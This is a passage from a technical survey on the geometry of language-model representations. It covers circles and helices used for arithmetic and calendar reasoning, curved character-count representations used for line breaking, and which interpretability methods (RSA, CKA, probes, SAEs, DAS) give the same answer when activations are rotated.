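One proposal is that language models add by combining angles, like the hands of a clock. For 27 + 48, the numbers are at 252 and 288 degrees on the circle with period 10. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same as 180, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 97.2 and 172.8 degrees, which add up to 270, the position of 75. Circles with shorter periods make the answer more precise, because neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart on the period-10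 circle and only 3.6 degrees apart on the period-100 circle.

To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's activity for a number with the fitted helix. At the best layer, this raised the score of the right sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activity and 6.13 for its first nine principal components. The principal components did better than the helix on three of five other tasks, including integer division, so the helix leaves out something those tasks use. Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not isolate the step that combines the angles.

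Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, came closer to finding that step in Llama 3.1 8B. The model has the circles for weekdays and months that Engels and colleagues described, but it does not add by rotating them. To find the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers transferred the internal sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they transferred the sum from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114.

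The model's addition relies mostly on 28 MLP neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron writes a vector in its group's plane, and together the vectors point to the angle of the sum. On questions about days, months and hours, about 17 of the neurons read one number through the gate and the other through the second factor, then multiply the two, which is the kind of operation needed to combine angles.

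The model seems to calculate with circles, but their periods come from base-10 arithmetic rather than the calendar. These circles could be oriented arbitrarily in the residual stream, but the multiplication takes place in individual neurons, whose axes are not arbitrary. Feucht and colleagues studied only forward addition in one model, and they did not trace how the model converts 14 to February.

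### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete account of a model using a curve. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it must track how many characters the current line contains.

The residual stream's average activity for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve in numerical order, and six dimensions contained 95% of the variance among these averages. A linear readout also predicted the count very well, with an R² of 0.985, which on its own might suggest that the model stores the count along a single direction.

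A curve has an advantage when the model compares the count with the line's width. In a simplified version, put count i at angle iθ and width k at angle kθ, with θ small enough that the curve does not come full circle. An attention head that turns the count forward by five characters gets the dot product

cos((k − i − 5)θ),

which is largest when five characters remain, whatever the width. With one number for each quantity, the head could only multiply them. The product is 1,800 for 40 characters in a line of 45 and 6,000 for 60 characters in a line of 100, although the first line is much nearer its end.

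Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work in this way. Before a head applies its weights, the vectors for counts and widths have a cosine of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the cosine is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. The exact cosine depends partly on how one writes the query and key weights, but the attention scores do not. One head alone gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model distinguishes them by adding the outputs of several heads with different offsets. Later, the model represents the remaining space and the next word's length in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

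Removing the six-dimensional subspace greatly changed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activity with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum". These tests connect the curve to behaviour more fully than the weekday experiments do, though for only one task in one model.

### Units that each cover part of a curve

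Gurnee and colleagues found the curve through ten learned features, each active over part of the range. One responds to counts of about 35 to 55, and another to counts of about 45 to 65. They compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Grid cells divide their torus in a similar way.

Suppose two neighbouring features have directions d₁ and d₂. If only the first is active, the reconstruction is at d₁. If both are active at half strength, it is halfway between d₁ and d₂, slightly off the curve. Ten features therefore approximate the curve with a chain of short segments, which here reproduced the 150 averages well. The features and the curve both describe the same activity, but a list of features does not show which segments are next to each other.

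Native units could cover a curve in the same way, each with a clear meaning, so finding a curve is not evidence against meaningful units.

In practice, the learned features that cover a curve often overlap. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two simpler arrangements. A few features can span the whole space that contains the curve, or many narrow ones can each cover a separate stretch. The autoencoders they trained on Llama 3.1 8B fell between the two, with many overlapping and partly redundant features. Among the features for calendar years, some tracked the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

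*The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a curve in a language model that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". Reconstructing the curve takes 23 autoencoder features, with automatic labels such as words beginning with "Hor", statistical correlation and the sides of triangles. Someone reading these labels one at a time would be unlikely to think of rhyme.

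### Linear features with more than one dimension

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates two claims in the hypothesis that features correspond to directions. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional, which these shapes may seem to contradict. The second, which he argues is the only important one, is that features behave linearly, meaning that the model combines them by addition and changes a feature's intensity by scaling its vector.

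A circle can satisfy the second claim without the first. If a day has intensity s, its contribution to the stream is sVc(k), and the model can add other features to it. Changing s moves the point along a ray from the origin, and changing the day moves it to another ray. A circular feature is therefore a continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none of which is privileged. Training a probe for "Wednesday" still yields a direction, and adding a vector can still change the day.

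Olah thinks that most interpretability research could adapt easily to multidimensional features, whereas a failure of linearity would reopen basic questions, such as how to interpret a model's weights. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this broader sense. On this view, researchers can do without one-dimensional features but need not reject them, because a circle can also be described as a set of related directions. Olah suggests that continuity could help decide between the two descriptions. If a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours a single multidimensional feature.

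### What lies between the days

Steering experiments provide some evidence for continuity. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average activity for each day of the week in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. They then moved the activity from one day to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. On an ideal circle, the straight path between days three steps apart comes within 22% of the radius from the centre.

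Along the curve, probability moved steadily through the days in between, while along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. The outputs strayed from the model's normal ones by a total of 0.34 for the curve and 0.93 for the line. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the curve did about 2.8 times better on average. This is good evidence that steering should follow the arrangement of the days, but weaker evidence that the positions between them mean anything, because a chain of straight segments from each day to the next would also pass through the days in order.

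Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested those positions directly in *Spokes, not a Ring*. In the same model, steering in layer 28, near the output, changed the predictions smoothly. Steering in layer 2 changed them little near each day and rapidly between days, as if the model were switching among seven states.

Time of day did not move the activity far into the gaps between days either. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shift the activity for a day towards its neighbours. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts, but clock times moved the activity by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Moving the activity halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move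 off the circle changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt left it unclear which of two days was meant, the activity moved inwards from one of them instead of around the circle.

By Olah's criterion, the weekdays look more like seven one-dimensional features arranged in a circle. Seven isolated points are also reducible under the strict definition used by Engels and colleagues, because a line can pass exactly through two of them. On this view, the plane has seven special directions, which rotate with the axes and need not align with any unit. Their order still reflects a real pattern in text, where, as Goodfire points out, "Monday" appears near "Sunday" and "Tuesday" more often than near other days.

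This result may not extend to other shapes. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are already discrete and that colour would be a fairer test. The character count is also a better candidate for a continuous feature than weekdays, because it has many ordered values and the model's estimates blur neighbouring counts together.

### How many shapes there are

Goodfire researchers took part in the studies by Wurgaft, Feucht, Bhalla and their colleagues, which the company presented in *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026). The series' opening post calls geometric structures the data structures of neural networks. Bhalla and colleagues likewise expect curved structures to be the units of computation, although they admit that the word "manifold" is "partly hope". The evidence for individual shapes varies widely.

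| Feature | How researchers found the shape | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Days and months | Grouping autoencoder features | Replacing the point on the circle changed answers |
| Years of the 20th century | Grouping autoencoder features | Not part of the calendar interventions |
| Numbers | Chosen in advance | The fitted helix could replace real activity in addition |
| Character counts | Following features active in one prompt | Removing or replacing the count affected line breaks |
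| Letters and ages | Chosen in advance | Steering along the curve gave more natural outputs |
| Colours and temperature | Chosen in advance, then found again by an automatic search | Steering changed outputs smoothly |
| Uncertainty in scientific text | Automatic search | Geometry only |
| Rhymes with "-ore" | Automatic search | Geometry only |

Most of the shapes backed by causal evidence represent quantities whose order people already knew. Such concepts are the easiest to test, but they are also the most likely to form a line or a circle, so we can infer little from them about how a model represents irony or a legal argument. None of these studies measures what share of a model's features belong to such shapes.

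Automatic search may have found few multidimensional features because the methods were weak. Engels and colleagues could not tell whether few exist, or whether they had failed to interpret some, their grouping method had missed some, or most have more than two dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues later found that grouping by cosine similarity may not put together features that cover different parts of the same curve, because these can point in very different directions. They instead used a model from physics that estimates which features tend to be active together or exclude one another, after allowing for how often each is active. This separated the features for colours, days and temperature more clearly, but the comparison involved only nine features.

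Individual features also remain useful for finding shapes. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study line breaking without them and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities the model did not represent cleanly. The curve later gave a simpler explanation than the many separate features, but working it out took a lot of effort and required knowing which quantity to vary. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* accepts that autoencoders remain useful and that finding shapes is "only half the battle" without knowing how the model computes with them.

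Even a complete catalogue of shapes would leave out the small advantage of the native axes that de Varda and colleagues measured.

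## Which interpretability methods give the same answer after a rotation

Some methods give the same results when the axes are rotated, so they cannot detect any advantage of the native axes. Others depend on the axes even where the axes may be arbitrary. One can usually tell which kind a method is by replacing the activation vector x in its formula with Qx, where Q is a rotation matrix, and checking whether the result changes.

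### Two versions of the test

In the simpler version of the test, a researcher multiplies the recorded activity by a rotation Q and repeats the analysis. The network doesn't change, so this works for any recording, including one from a brain.

In the other version, the researcher also adjusts the network's weights so that it computes the same function as before. Methods that intervene on a network need this version, because an unadjusted network would process a rotated vector as if it had not been rotated. SliceGPT rotates the residual stream this way, and *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisers, describes the operation as a coupled rotation of all the matrices that read from or write to the stream. Oskin points out that the rotation can no longer be chosen freely if some of these matrices are frozen.

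A result is invariant under a rotation Q if it stays the same, like the distance between two activity vectors. It is equivariant if it rotates in the same way, like a direction w that becomes Qw. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calls a learning algorithm rotationally invariant if applying the same rotation to the training data and the test example leaves its prediction unchanged. If the algorithm involves chance, only the distribution of its predictions has to stay the same.

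### Comparing patterns of activity

Put the recorded activity in a matrix X, with one row per input and one column per unit. A rotation turns X into XQᵀ, and

(XQᵀ)(XQᵀ)ᵀ = XQᵀQXᵀ = XXᵀ.

The entries of XXᵀ are the dot products between the network's responses to each pair of inputs. Any method that uses only these dot products gives the same answer after a rotation.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gives the same answer after a rotation if it measures Euclidean distances. A researcher tabulates the distances between a system's responses to every pair of stimuli, does the same for a second system, and compares the two tables (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023, *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*). The squared distance between two responses is xᵢ·xᵢ − 2xᵢ·xⱼ + xⱼ·xⱼ, which contains only dot products, and rotation doesn't change those.

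Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks, looks at first as if it compares units. For two networks with activity X and Y, after subtracting each unit's average over the inputs, the score is

‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. YᵀX has one entry for each pair of units, but the sum of its squared entries equals the sum of (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ(YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ over all pairs of inputs. The same identity applies to the denominator, so rotating either network leaves the score unchanged.

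Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should give the same answer after a rotation, partly because gradient descent from symmetric random weights has no preferred axes. This reason doesn't apply to networks trained with Adam. They also show that a measure can be invariant to too much. If a measure is unchanged by every invertible linear map, it gives the same score to all representations that have at least as many units as input examples and linearly independent responses to those examples.

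A rotation leaves the variances found by PCA unchanged (invariant) and turns the components with the axes (equivariant), as in the recordings from motor cortex.

### Probes, steering and patching

A ridge probe is a linear readout with a penalty on the sum of its squared weights. It minimises

Σ(y − w·x)² + λ‖w‖²,

where y is the feature to predict and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Since (Qw)·(Qx) = w·x and ‖Qw‖ = ‖w‖, the weights Qw do exactly as well on the rotated data as w did on the original data. The best weights therefore turn with the axes, and the predictions are the same. Ng proves this for logistic regression with the same penalty.

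Difference-of-means steering takes the average activity over inputs with some property, subtracts the average over inputs without it, and adds a multiple c of the resulting vector d to the network's activity x. After a rotation Q, the difference becomes Qd, so steering produces Qx + cQd = Q(x + cd). If the next layer's weights have changed to match, it computes the same output as the original layer would from x + cd, so the network's behaviour is the same. Whole-vector patching, which replaces the activity for one input with the activity x′ for another, is also equivariant, because Qx′ has the same effect on the adjusted network as x′ had on the original.

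Patching only part of a vector requires choosing which part. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn this choice. A researcher first proposes an algorithm that the network might implement, with an intermediate variable such as whether two objects match. DAS then looks for a subspace that carries the variable. It runs the network on a base input, replaces the activity in that subspace with the activity for a source input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. With a learned rotation R, the patched activity is

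x* = Rᵀ(P₀Rx_base + P₁Rx_source),

where P₁ keeps the first k rotated coordinates and P₀ keeps the rest. Training adjusts only R, while the network stays frozen. If the activity becomes Qx, the rotation RQᵀ gives

(RQᵀ)ᵀ(P₀RQᵀQx_base + P₁RQᵀQx_source) = Qx*.

Because DAS can use any rotation, the best achievable accuracy is the same in every basis. The search can still reach a different solution if it always starts from the native axes.

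Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, and its output is true if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. The base input (0, 1) gives the hidden activity (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the first base input with the source's value should make the output true. But swapping only h₁ gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the output is still false. Rotating the hidden activity back by 20 degrees, swapping the first coordinate, and rotating forward again gives a sum of 1.88, so the output is true.

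They then trained a ReLU network to judge whether two pairs of objects were both matching or both differing, as opposed to one of each. DAS found subspaces in the first hidden layer for the two comparisons, and swapping their contents had the predicted effect up to 100% of the time. A search over groups of whole neurons reached 60%, and the set of neurons closest to the DAS solution reached 73%, where chance is about 50%. The variables were therefore spread across neurons, even though the ReLU fixes the axes of this layer. Repeating the whole-neuron tests in randomly rotated axes would show whether the original axes helped.

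Successfully aligning a network with an algorithm is informative partly because the map is restricted to rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, arbitrarily complex maps can align a network perfectly with any algorithm. Non-linear maps also reached more than 80% accuracy on networks with random weights. Even with rotations, Geiger and colleagues could raise a random network's accuracy above chance when its hidden layer was far larger than its 16-dimensional input, but not when the layer was small.

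### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activity vector x into a code f, from which it reconstructs x:

f = ReLU(Ex + b), x̂ = Df + c.

Each entry of f is called a latent, and column dᵢ of the dictionary D is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction. In the formulation that *Aligned Training* (2026) uses, training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The penalty favours codes with few active latents. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty just by making the codes smaller and the dictionary vectors longer.

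Now rotate the data to Qx, and replace E with EQᵀ, D with QD and c with Qc. The new code is

ReLU(EQᵀQx + b) = ReLU(Ex + b) = f,

so every latent has the same activity as before. The reconstruction becomes Qx̂, the error is unchanged because ‖Qx − Qx̂‖ = ‖x − x̂‖, and the penalty is unchanged because ‖Qdᵢ‖ = ‖dᵢ‖. For every SAE trained on the original data, there is an equally good one with the same codes for the rotated data.

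Rotating a sparse code, rather than the data, generally destroys its sparsity. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns the code (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), which has two active latents instead of one. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) contrasts sparse dictionaries with PCA, whose loss stays the same if the chosen components are rotated among themselves. An SAE thus has privileged axes of its own, but its objective doesn't depend on whether they line up with the network's units.

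Training can still produce different features after a rotation. Even with an optimiser that ignores the axes, rotating the data but not the random starting weights is equivalent to rotating the starting weights but not the data, which is much like choosing a new random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features recurred across seeds. Removing this source of variation would require rotating the starting weights along with the data.

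Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that each unstable feature contributes little to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, but that together these features reflect low-dimensional subspaces that recur. SAEs with different seeds divide these subspaces into different directions. A comparison of SAEs trained before and after a rotation should therefore include subspaces as well as single latents.

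Adam rescales each entry of E and D separately, which adds a dependence on the axes that rotating the starting weights cannot remove. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) show how this can affect a small ReLU network that classifies points in a plane. Adam learned a bent boundary between the classes, close to the best possible one. After they rotated the data by less than 6 degrees, it learned a straight boundary that was worse than the one from ordinary gradient descent. Running Adam in axes derived from the gradients removed the problem.

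It is unclear how far this carries over to SAEs. Maes and colleagues found that separately rotating the weights into each unit didn't slow the training of GPT-2, which suggests a milder effect, but they measured training speed rather than which features the model learned. One could test this by training SAEs on unrotated and rotated activity, with matching starting weights, and checking whether they differ more than SAEs trained with different random seeds.

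Equivariance also limits how researchers can reuse a result. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which studies models up to the size of Pythia-70m, proposes that transformers trained from different seeds have residual streams that differ roughly by a rotation. If so, an SAE encoder or steering vector from one model works in another only to the extent that the rotation leaves its directions unchanged, unless researchers first apply that rotation to it.

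### Splitting the weights instead of the activity

Parameter decomposition looks for components in a network's weights. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ,

and trains them so that the network needs only a few for any one input. Each part reads along direction v_c and writes along direction u_c. There is little point in rotating recorded activity alone here, because the method works on the weights. If a matrix reads from the residual stream, the coupled rotation changes it to

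WQᵀ = Σ_c u_c(Qv_c)ᵀ,

so each part reads along a rotated direction and still writes the same thing. The decomposition is equivariant as long as the training measures simplicity by the number of active parts or their rank. A penalty on the size of individual weights would bring the axes back.

For a matrix that feeds an MLP layer, each entry of u_c corresponds to a particular neuron, and the non-linearity means these entries can't be rotated freely. A decomposition can therefore give evidence about neurons. If u_c has only one non-zero entry, that part of the decomposition belongs to a single neuron. Many non-zero entries suggest that those neurons work together.

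### Methods that depend on the axes

The redness and roundness example shows how a rotation changes unit-level results. Before the 45-degree rotation, the object (3, 1) activates unit 1 more than the object (2.5, 0) does, because it is redder. Afterwards, they activate unit 1 at 1.41 and 1.77, so the second object comes first in a list of top-activating examples.

Single-unit ablation also gives a different result after the rotation. Switching off unit 1 in the original layer turns (3, 1) into (0, 1), which removes the redness and leaves the roundness unchanged. Switching off unit 1 in the rotated layer gives (0, 2.83), which is (2, 2) in the original coordinates, so the object loses some redness and gains some roundness.

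Attribution methods divide an output among the units, for example by multiplying each unit's activity by the output's gradient with respect to that unit. If the output is the redness, the gradient in the original layer is (1, 0), and the two units receive shares of 3 and 0. After the rotation, the gradient is (0.71, 0.71) and the shares are 1 and 2. The total is 3 in both cases because rotation preserves dot products, but the shares depend on the axes.

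Non-negative matrix factorisation describes activity as a sum of non-negative patterns with non-negative strengths. It usually cannot run on rotated data, because a rotation introduces negative numbers. Methods that match single units between networks also depend on the axes, so they can be used in rotation tests.

### A ridge probe and a sparse probe

An L1 probe replaces the ridge penalty with λ Σ|wᵢ|, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. A rotation preserves the sum of squared weights but not the sum of their absolute values. Rotating the weights (1, 0) by 45° gives about (0.71, 0.71), which raises the sum of absolute values from 1 to about 1.41.

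Suppose redness and roundness are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and both probes are trained to predict redness using average squared error. With λ = 0.25, the ridge probe divides each unit's covariance with redness by 1.25. With λ = 0.5, the L1 probe moves each covariance 0.25 closer to zero, stopping at zero. The covariances are (1, 0) in the native axes and (0.87, 0.50) after a 30-degree rotation. The same rotation gives the object (3, 1) the coordinates (2.10, 2.37).

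| Probe | Native weights | Predicted redness | Weights after rotation | Predicted redness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | (0.80, 0) | 2.40 | (0.69, 0.40) | 2.40 |
| L1 | (0.75, 0) | 2.25 | (0.62, 0.25) | 1.88 |

In the original coordinates, the L1 probe's new weights are (0.66, −0.09), so it now rates an object as less red the rounder it is.

The change is much greater with more units. If one of 100 units carries redness, a random rotation spreads it over all of them, with a typical covariance of 0.1 between each unit and redness. The same L1 penalty then leaves only about one unit with a non-zero weight, and that weight is tiny, while the ridge probe's predictions don't change.

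If a feature does live in a single unit, a method that ignores the axes, such as a ridge probe, cannot take advantage of that. Ng proves that for any rotationally invariant learner, there is a problem with only one relevant input where the number of training examples needed grows at least in proportion to the total number of inputs. For logistic regression with an L1 penalty, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the total. In an experiment with 100 training examples and one relevant input, the L1 version remained accurate with 1,000 inputs, while the error of the L2 version, which penalizes squared weights, approached 50%, no better than guessing.

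### Preparation steps that bring the axes back

Preprocessing the data can make an otherwise rotation-invariant analysis depend on the axes. The most common case is z-scoring, which divides each unit's activity by its own standard deviation. Ng notes that PCA loses its invariance if one first rescales the inputs to equal variance.

Z-scoring each unit before PCA can make the result depend on the rotation. Suppose one unit encodes redness with a variance of 9, and another encodes roundness with a variance of 1. In PCA on the raw activity, the first component has 90% of the variance before and after any rotation. Z-scoring the original units gives both a variance of 1, so the first component's share falls to 50%. After a 45-degree rotation, both units have a variance of 5, so z-scoring shrinks them equally and the share stays at 90%. Subtracting each unit's average over the inputs doesn't cause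 this dependence, because the average vector rotates with the activity.

RSA can also give a different answer after a rotation, depending on how dissimilarity is measured. Many researchers measure the dissimilarity of two activity patterns as 1 − r, where r is their correlation across units. Computing r involves subtracting each pattern's average over the units, and a rotation generally changes that average. For the objects (3, 1) and (0, 1), the centred patterns are (1, −1) and (−0.5, 0.5), so r is −1. After the 45-degree rotation, both centred patterns are (−0.71, 0.71) and r is 1. The dissimilarity falls from its maximum of 2 to zero, although the distance between the objects stays the same.

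With two units, r can only be 1 or −1, so this case is extreme. But the problem remains in large populations whose activity is mostly positive, such as firing rates. Suppose two patterns both have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5 across neurons, and are uncorrelated. A random rotation shrinks the means to nearly zero, and r rises from 0 to about 0.5. Using the cosine avoids the problem because it doesn't subtract a mean. Using only rotations that leave the all-equal direction in place, like those that LayerNorm permits, also avoids it.

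Kornblith and colleagues also note that canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is invariant to rotation, but a popular variant, projection-weighted CCA, is not. The variant weights each matched direction by the sum of the absolute values of its dot products with single units. The weights would be invariant if it used squares instead of absolute values.

| Method | Effect of a rotation |
|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean or cosine distances, linear CKA, CCA | Invariant |
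| PCA | Variances invariant, components equivariant |
| Ridge probes | Weights equivariant, predictions invariant |
| Difference-of-means steering, whole-vector patching | Equivariant, with adjusted weights |
| Distributed alignment search | Equivariant, apart from where the search starts |
| Sparse autoencoders | Equivariant objective, but the starting weights and Adam can change the result |
| Parameter decomposition of the residual stream's matrices | Equivariant if no penalty applies to single weights |
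| Top-activating examples, ablation and attribution for single units | Changes |
| L1 and other sparse probes, unit matching, projection-weighted CCA | Changes |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | Changes, and often cannot run |
| RSA with correlation distance | Changes unless the all-equal direction stays in place |
| Any method after z-scoring each unit | Changes in general |

### When it matters

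Where rotation is a symmetry of the network, as in the residual stream, a statement like "coordinate 512 tracks plural nouns" could be true of one model and false of another that gives identical outputs. The statement therefore doesn't describe the function the model computes, though it could still be informative about how training shaped the first model.

A rotation is not a symmetry of an MLP's hidden layer. A researcher can rotate the recorded activations, but the rotated units are not units of any equivalent network. Single-neuron ablation gives a different answer after a rotation, but that is not a reason to avoid using it there.

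Godfrey and colleagues found this difference in image classifiers when they repeated the test that compares units with labelled visual concepts. Rotating the activity of an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced the number of interpretable units. The number didn't fall in a version with no activation function at that point, or in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has none there, but both networks had far fewer interpretable units even before rotation. Godfrey and colleagues also built a version of CKA for the narrower symmetries of a ReLU layer. Fitting the measure to the layer seems better than requiring rotational invariance everywhere. Rotational invariance would also be too weak for the queries and keys in attention, whose symmetries include transformations that change angles.

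A rotation-invariant method discards any information that depends on the native axes, as de Varda and colleagues note about RSA with Euclidean distances. Its results are therefore not evidence that the axes are arbitrary, because they would be the same even if the axes were not.

A method that depends on the axes has the opposite weakness. It returns a result for each unit whether or not the units are special, so it needs a random-rotation control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such controls and gives a simple test. A researcher repeats the analysis on B randomised versions and counts the number k that score at least as well as the real one. The p-value is

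p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

With 20 rotations, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048. If the method is invariant, every rotated version ties with the original, so k = B and p = 1. Checking an invariant method therefore requires a comparison other than random rotations.

### Dead salmon and random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. The paper argues that interpretability has a deeper version of this problem and recommends repeating analyses on networks with random weights.

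Linear probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing would. But at no layer did their accuracy differ significantly from that of probes on the same layer in 100 randomly initialised copies. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the random copies. Words themselves carry a lot of information about sentiment and grammar, and much of it survives a pass through random layers. Rotating the activity would not have revealed how much of the probes' accuracy was possible without training BERT, because a suitably regularised probe gives the same predictions after any rotation.

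In a third example, training did add some spatial structure, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. Probes could predict the locations of places from Pythia-160m's token embeddings alone, with an R² of about 0.45. Random layers on top of the trained embeddings reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly.

SAEs have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. For a sample of latents, a language model described each latent from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models, especially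 the larger ones. In a control where each occurrence of a token received a new random vector, the scores were close to chance.

Descriptions of SAE latents may score well even for a random network because the network still gives each token a consistent representation. An SAE can therefore find latents that respond to one particular token, and these are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues distinguished trained models from random ones by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, while in random models the latents remained tied to one or a few tokens. High description scores therefore don't show that an SAE has found something the model learned, even though the SAE's objective is equivariant.

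### Strong signals and important ones

Two methods can each give the same answer after a rotation and still disagree with each other. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine one system that uses 99% of its neurons for signal A and 1% for signal B, and another that does the reverse. Linear regression can predict each system's activity from the other's, so by that measure they are identical. By representational similarity analysis (RSA), they are very different, because RSA gives more weight to signals with more variance. A rotation doesn't change how much variance each signal has, so the disagreement remains.

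The share of variance a feature explains can be a poor guide to how much a network uses it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Biases*, discuss networks that learned two tasks at once, both perfectly, from 32 binary inputs. The easy task was to report one input, and the hard task was to report whether four other inputs contained an odd number of ones. In the last hidden layer, the easy answer explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard answer only about 5%, although the output depended on both in the same way.

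PCA and RSA then gave misleading results. The first few principal components separated the inputs by the easy answer and showed little sign of the hard one. According to RSA, a network that did both tasks was very similar to one that did only the easy task and very different from one that did only the hard task. Networks trained only on the hard task weren't particularly similar to each other by this measure. Part of the reason is that networks can compute the same non-linear feature in several ways that aren't related by any linear map.

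Ridge probes have a milder form of the same bias. If a direction carries a feature with variance v, and nothing else varies along it, the probe recovers a fraction v/(v + λ) of the feature, where λ is the ridge penalty. With λ = 5, the probe recovers 91% of a feature with variance 50 and 50% of a feature with variance 5.

Analysing single units instead doesn't remove the bias. In the same networks, most units responded to the easy feature, and even the units that carried information about the hard feature usually responded more to the easy one. Lampinen and colleagues note that soft matching, which compares units rather than geometry, has a similar weakness because it relies on correlations between units. Interventions can show that a weak signal affects behaviour, but researchers often use PCA, regression or clustering to choose where to intervene, so they may never test the signals these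 methods miss.
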